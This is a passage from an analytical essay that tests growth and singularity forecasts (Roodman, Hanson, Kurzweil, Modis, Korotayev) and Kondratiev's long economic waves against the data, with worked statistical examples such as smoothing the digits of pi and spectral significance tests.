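The 32 has little effect far from 2030, where the curve is nearly the same as the old hyperbola. The formula gives a population of C/32, or 8.2 billion, in 2030 and a decline afterwards. It fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well.

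Yakovenko's forecast already looks doubtful. His maximum is 8.23 billion, and his figure for 2023 was 8.06 billion. The world has been adding about 70 million people a year, so it has probably passed his maximum by now, four years early, and is still growing. The decline he forecasts is even less plausible. Because his curve is symmetrical, it falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of 1.1% a year. About 0.8% of the world's people now die each year, so births would almost have to stop, or deaths rise steeply, for the population to fall that fast.

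The symmetry comes from the choice of formula, not from the data. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier modified the same hyperbola so that it levels off to a plateau. Yakovenko rejects that version because it puts the fastest absolute growth in the singularity year, whereas growth peaked long before 2030. His argument counts against Kapitza's formula, but not against a plateau in general.

### World output as one accelerating curve

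Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Humanity's earliest doublings of output perhaps took millennia, and the latest took from 2000 to 2019. He used a series that begins in 10,000 BCE and fitted an equation of the form

growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock,

where Y is output, s the rate at which people reinvest it and δ depreciation, the wearing out of what they have built and learnt. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If it is zero, growth is exponential. Any value above zero makes the curve hyperbolic in the long run, apart from the effects of depreciation and shocks.

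Roodman's model treats shocks as part of history, whereas earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated the gaps between curve and data as errors. An epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years also delays everything that depends on the wheel. The equation therefore produces a range of possible histories, and Roodman simulated 10,000 at a time. Most of the actual figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones.

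His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46%. Starting from output in 2019, the median simulated history reaches infinity in 2047, close to the date in the 2040s that Kurzweil forecast by a different method. The probability of no explosion is about 10⁻⁶⁹, assuming the equation is right.

The date depends a good deal on the data.

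| Data used | B | Median date of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Preferred series, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Bradford De Long's estimates, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

The last date has already passed. In the two rows for the preferred series, the predicted singularity was 31 years away with data to 2000 and 28 years away with data to 2019, so it came only three years closer in 19 years.

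If one ignores shocks and depreciation, a curve with B = 0.55 doubles in about 32% of the time left before its singularity. For a singularity in 2047, output in 2019 should have been growing by more than 6% a year and on course to double in nine years. The latest doubling had taken 19 years. The median forecast thus starts from a growth rate that the world economy has reached in single years but never sustained.

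Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally either. He argues that it marks the point where the equation leaves out something essential, such as the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output rose explosively and then collapsed to zero. In another simulation, of a small economy with four inputs, the outcome depended on the starting level of three of them. At 0.03117 the economy grew explosively after a long standstill, and at 0.03107 it never escaped poverty. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable, in both directions, than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

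### World output as a series of jumps

Robin Hanson, an economist, had proposed a different reading in 2000. He described two million years of world output as a succession of exponential modes, each with its own constant doubling time. In the version Roodman describes, output is a sum of terms,

Y = a₁e^(t/T₁) + a₂e^(t/T₂) + a₃e^(t/T₃) + …

The slowest-growing term starts out largest and dominates for a long time. A faster-growing term can be present from the beginning but too small to notice until it overtakes the rest and the growth rate jumps.

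Hanson's doubling times were roughly 220,000 years for foraging, 900 years for farming and 6 years for industry. World growth has not yet reached the industrial rate. Growth was therefore about 240 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and 150 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of nine days to about two weeks. Hanson suggested, without much confidence, that growth this fast might begin within a century.

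Hanson's modes follow one another like the phases of a cycle, but without a slump between them, and his formula doesn't explain why one mode should lead to the next. In Roodman's hyperbolic model, growth should already be speeding up visibly, whereas in Hanson's sum of exponentials it stays steady until shortly before the jump. If a new mode makes up a thousandth of the economy and doubles every two weeks, it needs ten doublings, or 20 weeks, to match everything else. Decades of steady growth would therefore be poor evidence that no jump was coming, which also makes Hanson's forecast very hard to test in advance.

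### How much the record can bear

Both readings rest on weak data. Estimates of ancient output are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person, so the early part of the output curve largely repeats the population curve. Roodman tested how much the forecast would change if the ancient figures were all too high or all too low. He multiplied each figure by a factor reflecting its uncertainty, which cut the earliest values by nearly two-thirds or raised them 2.7-fold. The median date moved only to 2050 or 2043, respectively, so the forecast is fairly robust to such errors. But the test shifted every figure in the same direction, so it cannot show whether growth between the dates they cover was smooth or came in bursts.

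Roodman and Hanson differ on whether growth has accelerated gradually or in separate jumps. Hanson projected the next jump from the ratios between the doubling times of successive growth modes. There have been only two large transitions since foraging, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he had only two ratios to work from. Davidson finds some evidence for each view. Kremer's five regions support a gradual feedback loop between people and ideas, but nineteenth-century growth was surprisingly fast by Roodman's own model, as one would expect if the Industrial Revolution had been a separate break. Many economic historians prefer a single break, with no steady acceleration before or after it.

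Growth since 1960 is the most damaging evidence against the smooth hyperbola. Roodman compared each observation with the model's forecast from earlier data alone. Output was above the forecasts from 1820 to 1913 but has been below them since 1960, by a wider margin with each successive figure. The figures since 1960 are also the most reliable in the series. In the most technologically advanced countries, output per person has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years without speeding up.

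The question remains open because steady 2% growth is hard to explain. In most models, growth stays exponential only if some quantity has exactly the right value. Growth explodes if the value is slightly higher and fades if it is slightly lower. Davidson thinks the most likely explanation of the past century is that a growing number of researchers has roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Forecasters who extend the 2% trend are relying on this balance, which may not last. Population growth is now slowing, so Davidson expects growth in income per person to slow too unless something changes.

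Most economists nonetheless expect growth to roughly follow its past trend. In a survey that Davidson reports, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100, and their average forecast was 2.1%. Davidson objects that the organisers showed the experts figures only for 1900 to 2000 and never asked about extreme outcomes. This is a reasonable objection to using the survey as evidence against explosive growth, but it doesn't make explosive growth more likely.

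### Making researchers out of capital

Davidson argues that AI could reverse the slowdown by restoring the feedback between output and ideas. In Kremer's model, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, but this stopped when higher incomes no longer led families to have more children. If machines could do research and most other work, a society could spend its extra output on more machines, which would produce more ideas and, in turn, more output. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate.

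The underlying argument concerns returns to scale. Doubling both factories and workers doubles output without any new technology, because the new factories can use the existing designs. If technology also improves, output more than doubles. Growth can then lead to further growth if output can be used to buy more of every important input, but today it cannot be used to buy more workers.

An obvious objection is that ideas get harder to find, as the 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law suggests. Roodman's equations allow a rough test. Let f be the share of production that depends on inputs nobody can increase by spending more. Let φ describe research: it is zero if a given budget always adds the same amount to technology, and negative if it adds less and less as technology advances. In the simplest case, growth explodes if

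f × (1 − φ) < 1,

and otherwise fades unless something outside the loop, such as a growing population, sustains it.

Roodman reworked the American figures that Bloom and colleagues had used and found φ of about −3. The condition for explosive growth then becomes f < 1/4. His example economy meets it, even though research gets much harder, because only natural resources are fixed and their share is 0.1. In present economies the number of workers also does not respond to output, and labour earns more than half of all income. This puts f well above 1/4, which is consistent with the absence of explosive growth since the demographic transition. On these figures, AI would have to take over enough work to bring the combined share of human labour and natural resources below 25% for growth to explode.

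Even this is probably too generous. The formula assumes that plentiful machines can always at least partly make up for whatever is scarce. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper, and f rises again. Davidson reports a related result from a model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which automating a fixed set of tasks speeds up growth only temporarily. Lasting acceleration needs continuing automation across goods, services and research.

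He has a stronger answer to the objection that 30% growth is far outside experience. Growth of 0.3% a year was unprecedented around 1400, and growth of 3% was unprecedented around 1900, so the same reasoning would have been wrong at least twice. He also expects physical limits to end any explosion, which rules out infinite growth but still allows a very large rise first. He judges explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, and stagnation highly plausible as well.

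This argument makes the old dates largely irrelevant. The year 2047 comes from a record in which the researchers were people and their numbers depended on food and birth rates. If machines restart the loop, the timing depends on when they can replace researchers and how quickly companies can build them, and neither appears in 12,000 years of output figures. Some later forecasts use an earlier threshold, the point at which AI can automate AI research.

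## Kurzweil's accelerating returns against Modis's S-curve

Some forecasters measure acceleration by how quickly the major turning points of history, from the first stars to the internet, follow one another, rather than by output figures. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the best-known list of such events, and Ray Kurzweil used it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to argue that progress will keep accelerating. Modis had already concluded from the same events that change had been fastest around 1990 and would slow down from then on.

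### How S-curves could add up to an exponential

Kurzweil accepts that every technology follows an S-curve and levels off once engineers have used up its potential. By then they have a strong reason to look for something better, and a new technology starts its own S-curve from a higher level. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to a critic published on Edge, Kurzweil calls the result a cascade of S-curves. He argues that repeated shifts to a new paradigm, or basic way of building the technology, turn these curves into one continuing exponential.

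Kurzweil calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), he attributes it to positive feedback, in which people use the best methods from one stage to create the next, as engineers use existing computers to design new chips. In the version Fisher and Severini summarise, each S-curve is steeper than the one before.

Computing is Kurzweil's main example. In *The future of accelerating intelligence* (2002), he plotted 49 famous machines from the previous century and found exponential growth through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth. He expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

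Suppose each technology multiplies performance by R over T years, and engineers then wait L years for its successor to take off. The S-curves themselves don't determine L. Performance grows by a factor of R every T + L years, so the average growth rate is ln R/(T + L). With R = 10, T = 10 and no wait, performance doubles about every three years. A ten-year wait before each successor stretches that to about six years, even though each technology is just as good as before. The envelope, the smooth curve along the whole series of S-curves, is exponential if R, T and L stay the same, and superexponential if the rounds keep getting shorter.

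### Kurzweil's dates and his record

Kurzweil has repeatedly forecast that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). By 2045 he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls this the singularity, but he doesn't expect anything to become infinite. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he compares the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which an outside observer can hardly see past.

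Kurzweil (2001) predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, finds such figures absurd if taken literally. He discusses Kurzweil's claims that the whole twentieth century amounts to 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the same amount of progress would next take 14 years, and then 7. If the time kept halving, 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a rate of progress that doubles every ten years gives nearly the same first two figures, about 13 and 7 years, followed by 4.5 and 3.4, and yields roughly 15,000 years of progress over the century. Exponential growth is therefore enough to explain these numbers, although Kurzweil claims that the growth rate is itself growing exponentially.

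Kurzweil's earlier predictions have a mixed record. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* compares two assessments of them, and the later predictions did much worse than the ten-year predictions for 2009. However, many of the 2009 predictions that had failed by 2012 had come true by 2020, so the essay concludes that Kurzweil was right about the direction but too optimistic about the pace. This is a weak defence, because his law mainly adds dates. Plenty of people in the 1990s expected computers to understand speech some day, but a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong.

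### Modis's measure of change

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined thirteen lists of major events since the big bang. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", lists from an encyclopaedia, a museum and a Nobel laureate, and one Modis drew up himself. The 302 dates fell into 28 clusters, and he treated each as one milestone.

He defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. If I is that common importance and ΔTᵢ is the gap after milestone i, the change it brings is

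ΔCᵢ = I/ΔTᵢ.

A milestone that comes 50 years before the next one thus counts as twice as much change as one that comes 100 years before. Modis then fitted two curves, plotting change against each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. In one, change grows by a constant percentage from each milestone to the next. In the other, it follows the slope of an S-curve, so it rises until the inflection point and then falls symmetrically.

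The forecast dates in the table come from *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), which counts from 1995, its date for the internet. The 2002 paper counted from 2000, so it put the first S-curve date at about 2038.

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
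| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The milestone dates predicted by the exponential curve bunch together because each gap is 47% as long as the one before, so all the remaining gaps add up to about 25 years. A curve that is exponential per milestone is therefore hyperbolic in calendar time. Modis rejected this on grounds of common sense. The S-curve also fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential.

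Each of those percentages is the probability that a correct curve would miss the data by at least as much, not the probability that the curve is correct, so neither fit fails the test. The two curves differ only near the end, where the gaps between milestones had stopped shrinking, with 50 years from modern physics to nuclear energy and DNA, then 45 years to the internet. The data are also weakest there. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis found its dates too coarse, so he relied on his own list. With only one date for a milestone, he could not calculate an error from the spread of dates, so he assigned the average error.

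In his review *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) concedes that the uncertainties are too large to take these fits seriously. He also criticises Kurzweil for taking the lists from Modis's articles, adding Modis's average of thirteen of them as another list, and then claiming fifteen independent sources.

### The milestone of 2023

Modis's update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* points out that none of the milestones the exponential fit had forecast for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts AI as a milestone of 2023, ten years earlier than the S-curve had forecast and 14 years later than the exponential had.

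Modis has since replaced the cosmic list with 14 human milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire, and refitted the S-curve. The peak, previously around 1990, now falls between the internet and AI. He expects the next milestone around 2050, probably a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

The last four gaps in the new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The latest is the shortest of all, so the data still show acceleration. The slowdown appears only in the fitted curve, which predicts that the next two gaps will be about 27 and 35 years. These results depend heavily on the date given to AI. If Modis had chosen 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would have been 17 years and the peak would have moved into the future.

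The assumption that all milestones are equally important is a bigger problem for AI than for the older milestones. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) treats AI as comparable in importance to the internet, but Kurzweil forecasts that AI will matter far more than any earlier invention. A method that gives every milestone the same weight cannot test that forecast.

Modis also suggests that population growth explains the peak. In his data, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, and his complexity curve lags the population curve by 23 to 25 years, about the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. He grants that the match doesn't prove causation. The idea resembles Kremer's link between people and ideas, and both would stop working as forecasts if machines took over much of the research.

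### Korotayev's singularity of 2029

Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted an equation to the events in Kurzweil's book, from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. The equation, which also appears in Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, is

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003.

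With an exponent so close to 1, this has the same simple hyperbolic form as von Foerster's population equation. Korotayev reads 2029 as an inflection point after which development slows, not as a date when infinitely many milestones will occur. He therefore agrees with Kurzweil about the past and roughly with Modis about the future. *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity* predicts less stress on people and organisations after such a point, since rapid change makes equipment obsolete early and leaves too little time for testing.

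Korotayev's formula predicts between four and five milestones from 2000 to the start of 2026, but Modis counts one. Either milestones are already arriving more slowly than the formula predicts, or people have yet to recognise the others.

The fit has an R² of 0.9989, where 1 would mean that the curve accounts for all the variation in the data, but this is poor evidence for the singularity's date. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2010 shortens its distance from the invention of writing by about 0.4% and its distance from 1950 by a quarter, so only the last few events help distinguish the two dates. Korotayev's 2017 slides also show a singularity in 2004, named after the Russian researchers Panov and Dyakonov. The data also don't settle what happens next. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, Modis's series fits the first half of an S-curve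 as well as a run-up to a singularity, and he preferred the S-curve.

### Crowding as an effect of memory

Milestones might crowd towards the present even if history were not accelerating, because people are more aware of recent events and have forgotten most older ones. Modis raises this doubt himself. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

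This effect could produce Korotayev's formula by itself. Suppose important events happen at a constant rate, and the share that people still consider important x years later is proportional to 1/x. A list compiled today will then contain k/x events per year from x years ago, where k is a constant. This is a hyperbola with its singularity on the day the list was compiled.

The calculated dates for the singularity have tended to fall within a few decades of the calculation. Adams, writing in 1909, arrived at 1921. Modis's exponential fit gave a date around 2020, some twenty years after he made it. Memory can't explain all of the crowding of inventions toward the present, since the twentieth century surely produced more of them than any century of the Stone Age. But nobody can tell from a list compiled in 2000 how much of the crowding is real. A fair test would need similar lists from, say,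 1800 and 1900, to see whether earlier lists give earlier dates.

### Ceilings that gave way

Besides his argument from milestones, Modis argues against Kurzweil that all natural growth follows S-curves, so a forecaster should look for the ceiling. This method worked well for AIDS in the United States. Modis fitted an S-curve to the data up to 1988, when some people feared for the survival of the species, and got a curve that levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths. The data followed the curve until 1995, after which deaths declined as treatment improved.

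The same approach failed for the internet. Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, found growth slowing everywhere and declared the boom years over. In the 2012 chapter, he wrote that American use had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population. According to Asymco's *On the future of the internet and everything* (2014), it stood at 81% that year. Modis forecast that use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. By the end of 2018 more than half of humanity was online, so even if everyone in the United States and the EU had been using the internet, the share elsewhere would still have been about 45%.

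Modis's forecast for chips was further off. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors per processor to double at most three more times, an eightfold increase. Intel's newest large processor then had about 3 billion transistors. Apple's M1 Max, released in 2021, has 57 billion, though that count includes its graphics circuits.

Modis based the three doublings on Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips. He also used chips to illustrate a rule of thumb that nothing can have a serious impact on society before it reaches about 10% of its final size. By that rule, anything that already matters can grow at most about tenfold. Yet personal computers already mattered a good deal in 1985, when Intel's leading processor had 275,000 transistors, and that number has since grown more than 200,000-fold. The rule works for a single S-curve with a known ceiling but fails when new manufacturing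 methods keep raising the ceiling, as Kurzweil's cascade implies.

Modis knows about cascades and has two answers. The first is that a larger S-curve encloses the whole cascade, and that product lifetimes, which are longest in the middle of that curve, indicate how far along it a technology is. In applying this to Microsoft Windows, he found that Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor appeared and that later versions were on course to last about half as long. He concluded that the technology was some 70 to 80% exhausted. Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP.

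His second answer is more useful. In *There will be no singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that slow periods separate the S-curves in a cascade, and that things regroup and reorganise during these lulls. In the 2012 chapter he adds that fast and slow periods last about equally long. He therefore expected the internet's decade of high growth to be followed by a decade of low growth, but that lull didn't come. Still, Modis at least tries to estimate the wait between technologies (L in the formula above), which Kurzweil leaves out.

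### The airspeed record

The speed record for aircraft shows how long the wait for the next technology can be. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of engines, from propellers to jets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and the next one replaced it. This fits the cascade Kurzweil describes, but the record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, with what the essay calls ramjets, because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

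An American SR-71 spy plane set the airspeed record in July 1976, and it has stood for fifty years. The record was about 976 km/h in 1945, so it doubled roughly every 17 years between then and 1976. If it had kept doubling at that rate, aircraft would now fly at about 28,000 km/h, fast enough to go into orbit.

The cascade stopped at that speed even though a faster technology existed. The X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft, had flown about twice as fast in 1967, but few people had a use for it. Airliners still cruise at about 900 km/h, as they did in the 1960s. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that Kurzweil picked examples that fit his law and left out the many technologies that broke it. The airspeed record is probably one of those exceptions.

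### Whether a successor arrives on time

In one online discussion, a participant argued that forecasters who simply extend curves do well because detailed analysis tends to exaggerate obstacles, which are easier to foresee than the ways around them. Sceptics often identify the limits of the current method correctly, the participant said, but a "surprise new thing" then takes over and the quantity people care about keeps growing.

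A critic asked why every new development should arrive at exactly the right time. He objected that a forecaster can't use a series of S-curves to predict how long the flat stretches will last, such as the AI winters. Someone replied that the winters are hard to find on a chart of computer chess performance. Another participant asked which trends the rule had been tested on, since anyone who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong about the next ten years.

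A further contribution granted that every exponential must end. A population of a thousand growing at 0.9% a year would equal the number of atoms in the observable universe after 20,000 years. But the limit could be close or many orders of magnitude away, and forecasters find it extremely hard to identify an inflection point before passing it. The first participant concluded only that extrapolation deserves some weight.

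The airspeed record fits that modest claim but not a law that successors always arrive. By Kurzweil's count, computing has changed paradigms four times, which is a small basis for predicting a fifth, and each time buyers were eager for faster machines. A forecaster who relies on the cascade therefore needs evidence that a successor is already in development and that someone will pay for it.

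## Kondratiev's long waves and the test for a real cycle

Modis expected fast and slow periods of change to last about equally long. In the 1920s, the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev had described a similar alternation in whole economies, with prices, interest rates and output growth rising and falling in long waves of about 50 years. This is the strictest kind of cyclical claim, because a roughly fixed period lets forecasters predict dates, which can turn out wrong.

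### How Kondratiev found his waves

Kondratiev directed the Conjuncture Institute in Moscow, which studied business conditions. *Are Long Waves 50 Years?* (Hecht, 2023) retraces his work. Kondratiev collected 25 series for England, France, the United States, Germany and the world as a whole, the longest beginning in the 1780s. They covered wholesale prices, wages, bond prices, foreign trade, bank deposits, and the output or use of coal, iron and lead.

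Where a series had a trend, he fitted a smooth curve by least squares and subtracted it. For some series the curve was a straight line, for others a polynomial with squared or cubed terms. For English lead output per head, for example, the trend was

log₁₀ y = 0.0278 − 0.0166x − 0.00012x²,

where x counts the years. He then replaced each remaining value with the average of the nine years centred on it, to remove ordinary business cycles, which last about nine years. Such an average multiplies the height of a regular wave of P years by sin(9π/P)/(9 sin(π/P)). It removes a nine-year wave completely and keeps 95% of the height of a 50-year one.

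Kondratiev dated the first long wave from about 1790 to the late 1840s and the second from then to the early 1890s. He placed the end of the third wave's upswing between 1914 and 1920. In the output series, growth slowed during downswings, but output rarely fell.

These dates are uncertain. Kondratiev took them from the unsmoothed figures and left open which method was best. For English wholesale prices, he put the first peak in 1814 and the next trough in 1849. When Hecht repeated the smoothing, he found the peak in 1803 and the trough in 1830. The 19-year difference in the trough is large, since each upswing or downswing lasts only about 25 years.

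Kondratiev argued that the waves came from within the capitalist economy, chiefly from the slow build-up and exhaustion of investment. Critics pointed to wars, new technologies and gold discoveries as outside causes. He replied that these themselves depended on economic conditions, and if he was right, the long wave is a true cycle.

### Schumpeter's clusters of innovation

Kondratiev had noticed that people make many important inventions during a downswing but apply them widely only in the next upswing. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter built on this observation in *Business Cycles* (1939), making innovation the main cause of the waves. In his theory innovations come in clusters, and each cluster pushes the economy out of one equilibrium and towards another. In *Global Technological Perspectives in the Light of Cybernetic Revolution*, Grinin and Grinin (2015) explain the timing by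 arguing that businesses look harder for new methods in a depression, and that those methods spread and speed up growth in the next phase.

Later researchers added more waves and assigned leading technologies to each. The table takes its technologies from Grinin and Grinin and its dates from *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010), which compiled them from Kondratiev and his successors.

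| Wave | Upswing begins | Downswing begins | Leading technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 1790 | 1810–1817 | textile machinery |
| Second | 1844–1851 | 1870–1875 | railways, coal, steel |
| Third | 1890–1896 | 1914–1929 | electricity, chemicals, heavy engineering |
| Fourth | 1939–1950 | 1968–1974 | cars, synthetic materials, electronics |
| Fifth | 1984–1991 | 2008–2010? | microelectronics, personal computers |

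The technologies in the last column were mostly chosen in hindsight. Grinin and Grinin assign steel to the second wave, but Korotayev and Tsirel quote another list in which the third wave is the age of steel. Electronics leads the fourth wave and microelectronics the fifth, although microelectronics grew directly out of electronics. With this much freedom, one can find a leading technology for almost any 50-year period.

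Schumpeter didn't test the timing either. He represented the economy as the sum of three sine waves, with periods of about 3, 9½ and 57 years, so that each long wave contained exactly six middle waves and each middle wave contained three short ones. According to Hecht, he never measured how well these curves matched any actual series. The economist Simon Kuznets complained in a 1940 review that Schumpeter had no usable statistical procedure to support such a rigid model.

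### Waves from random numbers

Smoothing can produce waves from random data. The decimal digits of π have no known pattern, so they can stand in for random numbers. If we treat the first 55 of them (1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, …) as yearly figures and apply Kondratiev's nine-year average, the value for year 5 is (1 + 4 + 1 + 5 + 9 + 2 + 6 + 5 + 3)/9 = 4.0. For year 6, the first 1 drops out and a 5 comes in, which gives 4.4. The table shows the first average and the main turning points after it.

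| Year | 5 | 11 | 24 | 42 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-year average | 4.0 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

The averages swing up and down with peaks 31 years apart, although no cycle produced the digits. Neighbouring averages share eight of their nine digits, so they can't differ by much, and their correlation is 8/9. The digits for years 11 to 14 happen to be high (8, 9, 7, 9), and they raise every average that includes any of them, which creates a hump twelve years wide.

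Economists call this the Slutsky effect, after Eugen Slutsky (also spelled Slutzky), who worked under Kondratiev in Moscow. In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, an English version of his 1927 paper, Slutzky (1937) took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery loan and added them up ten at a time. He plotted part of the result beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. The two curves look very similar, though he chose which part to plot.

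He then summed the resulting series in the same way. In one stretch of the new series, the waves kept nearly the same length for six periods. Every such pattern eventually broke down, and a different one replaced it. The lengths of the rises and falls in this series varied by 49% of their average, compared with 47% for 93 actual business cycles in twelve countries.

Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, distinguishes two interpretations of the result. In the "statistical" interpretation, the researcher creates the waves by averaging the data. In the "real" one, the economy itself adds up random events, just as a harvest depends on many days of rain, and the waves exist whether or not anyone smooths the data. Slutzky believed that business cycles were real and roughly regular, and suggested that chance might cause them. But forecasters can't use such waves to predict dates, because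 nobody knows when the current pattern will break down.

Kondratiev's slow price waves are visible in the raw figures, and a nine-year moving average barely changes them, so the Slutsky effect alone doesn't discredit his evidence. His treatment of the trend is a more serious problem.

### How the wrong trend makes a false wave

Suppose an economy grows by 1% a year for 50 years and by 3% a year for the next 50. It has one trend break and no cycle. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a parabola to the logarithm of output, as Kondratiev did for lead. The parabola bends gradually where the real series has a corner, so output lies above the fitted trend in some years and below it in others.

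| Year | 0 | 23 | 50 | 77 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output relative to the fitted trend | −6% | +4% | −9% | +4% | −6% |

The deviations form two complete waves, with peaks 53 years apart. When the break is in the middle of the record, this false period is always 53% of the record's length. Kondratiev fitted parabolas to series 63 to 113 years long, for which the same calculation gives false periods of about 34 to 60 years.

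Critics also objected to Kondratiev's trend curves more generally. George Garvy complained in 1943 that Kondratiev never made clear what the trend stood for. Korotayev and Tsirel quote the political scientist Joshua Goldstein, who argued that the equations were so elaborate that the remaining waves no longer described simple changes in the growth of production.

If the waves were partly an effect of detrending, longer records should give longer periods. Hecht applied Kondratiev's method to 16 of the series, which allows a rough check. The average period was 51 years in the seven series that cover more than a century and 42 years in the nine shorter ones. This difference is consistent with a detrending effect but doesn't prove one, because the shorter series all begin in 1827 or later. They therefore contain mainly the second and third waves, which may really have been shorter than the first.

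Hecht prefers a newer technique, the unobserved components model, which estimates the trend and several cycles together and lets the trend shift. This avoids the arbitrary step of subtracting a fixed curve first. He applies it to Kondratiev's data and to long British series from the Bank of England, and finds support for a cycle of about 50 years. But in Kondratiev's series, the estimated cycles are still longer in the long records, averaging 54 years, than in the short ones, where they average 45.

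### Looking for the wave in world output

Spectral analysis gives a more formal test. It treats a series as a sum of regular waves and measures the size of the wave at each period. A wave's power is the square of its height, and a spectrum is a plot of power against period or frequency. A strong, regular 50-year cycle would appear as a narrow peak at 50 years.

A peak isn't enough to show a cycle, because random series have peaks too. In economic data, each year usually tends to resemble the last, which gives slow waves more power than fast ones even when there is no cycle. The analyst therefore has to estimate how much power a random series with the same year-to-year resemblance would have at each period, and divide the observed power by that estimate. The probability of getting a ratio of at least x by chance is about e^(−x), which is 5% when x is 3.

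That formula holds only for a period chosen in advance. If someone examines N periods and reports the highest peak, the probability becomes 1 − (1 − e^(−x))^N. With 20 periods, a peak of x = 3 or higher appears by chance 64% of the time. Long-wave researchers can fairly say that Kondratiev named his period beforehand, although the usual range of 40 to 60 years leaves some room for choice.

Korotayev and Tsirel applied this test to the yearly growth of world output from 1871 to 2007. They found a peak at 52 to 53 years, but its significance depended on how they treated the years of war and depression.

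| Years replaced by an average growth rate | Probability of the 52-year peak arising by chance | Share of the variation in growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | not significant | about 5% |
| 1914–1919 and 1939–1946 | not significant | at most 8% |
| All of 1914–1946 | 6–7%, or 4–5% together with a 17-year wave | about 20%, including the 17-year wave |

In the original data, the long-wave peak hardly rose above what a random process would produce. A cycle of 13 to 15 years stood out more, but Korotayev and Tsirel traced it to the spacing of the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War. It disappeared when they replaced all the data from 1914 to 1946. To make the long wave significant at the 5% level, they also had to count the 17-year wave as part of it, on the grounds that three such waves fit almost exactly into 52 years. Other economists regard waves of about 17 years as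 a separate building cycle.

I think the case against replacing those years is stronger than the case for it. Two world wars and a depression caused huge swings that could hide a slower, gentler wave. But the replaced years make up a quarter of the record, and in one of the two datings that Korotayev and Tsirel use, they are exactly the downswing of the third wave. Kondratiev counted wars among the effects of the long wave, so a supporter of his theory can't easily dismiss them as outside interference. The early figures are also partly reconstructed. For 1871, yearly estimates exist only for countries that produced about half of the world's output.

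Korotayev and Tsirel also compare average growth rates, and in both of their datings growth is higher in every upswing than in the downswings next to it. For example, world output grew by 4.8% a year in the upswing from 1947 to 1973, by 3.0% in the downswing from 1974 to 1991, and by 3.5% in the upswing from then to 2007. This is weak evidence for a real cycle, because researchers chose the boundaries after seeing when growth changed.

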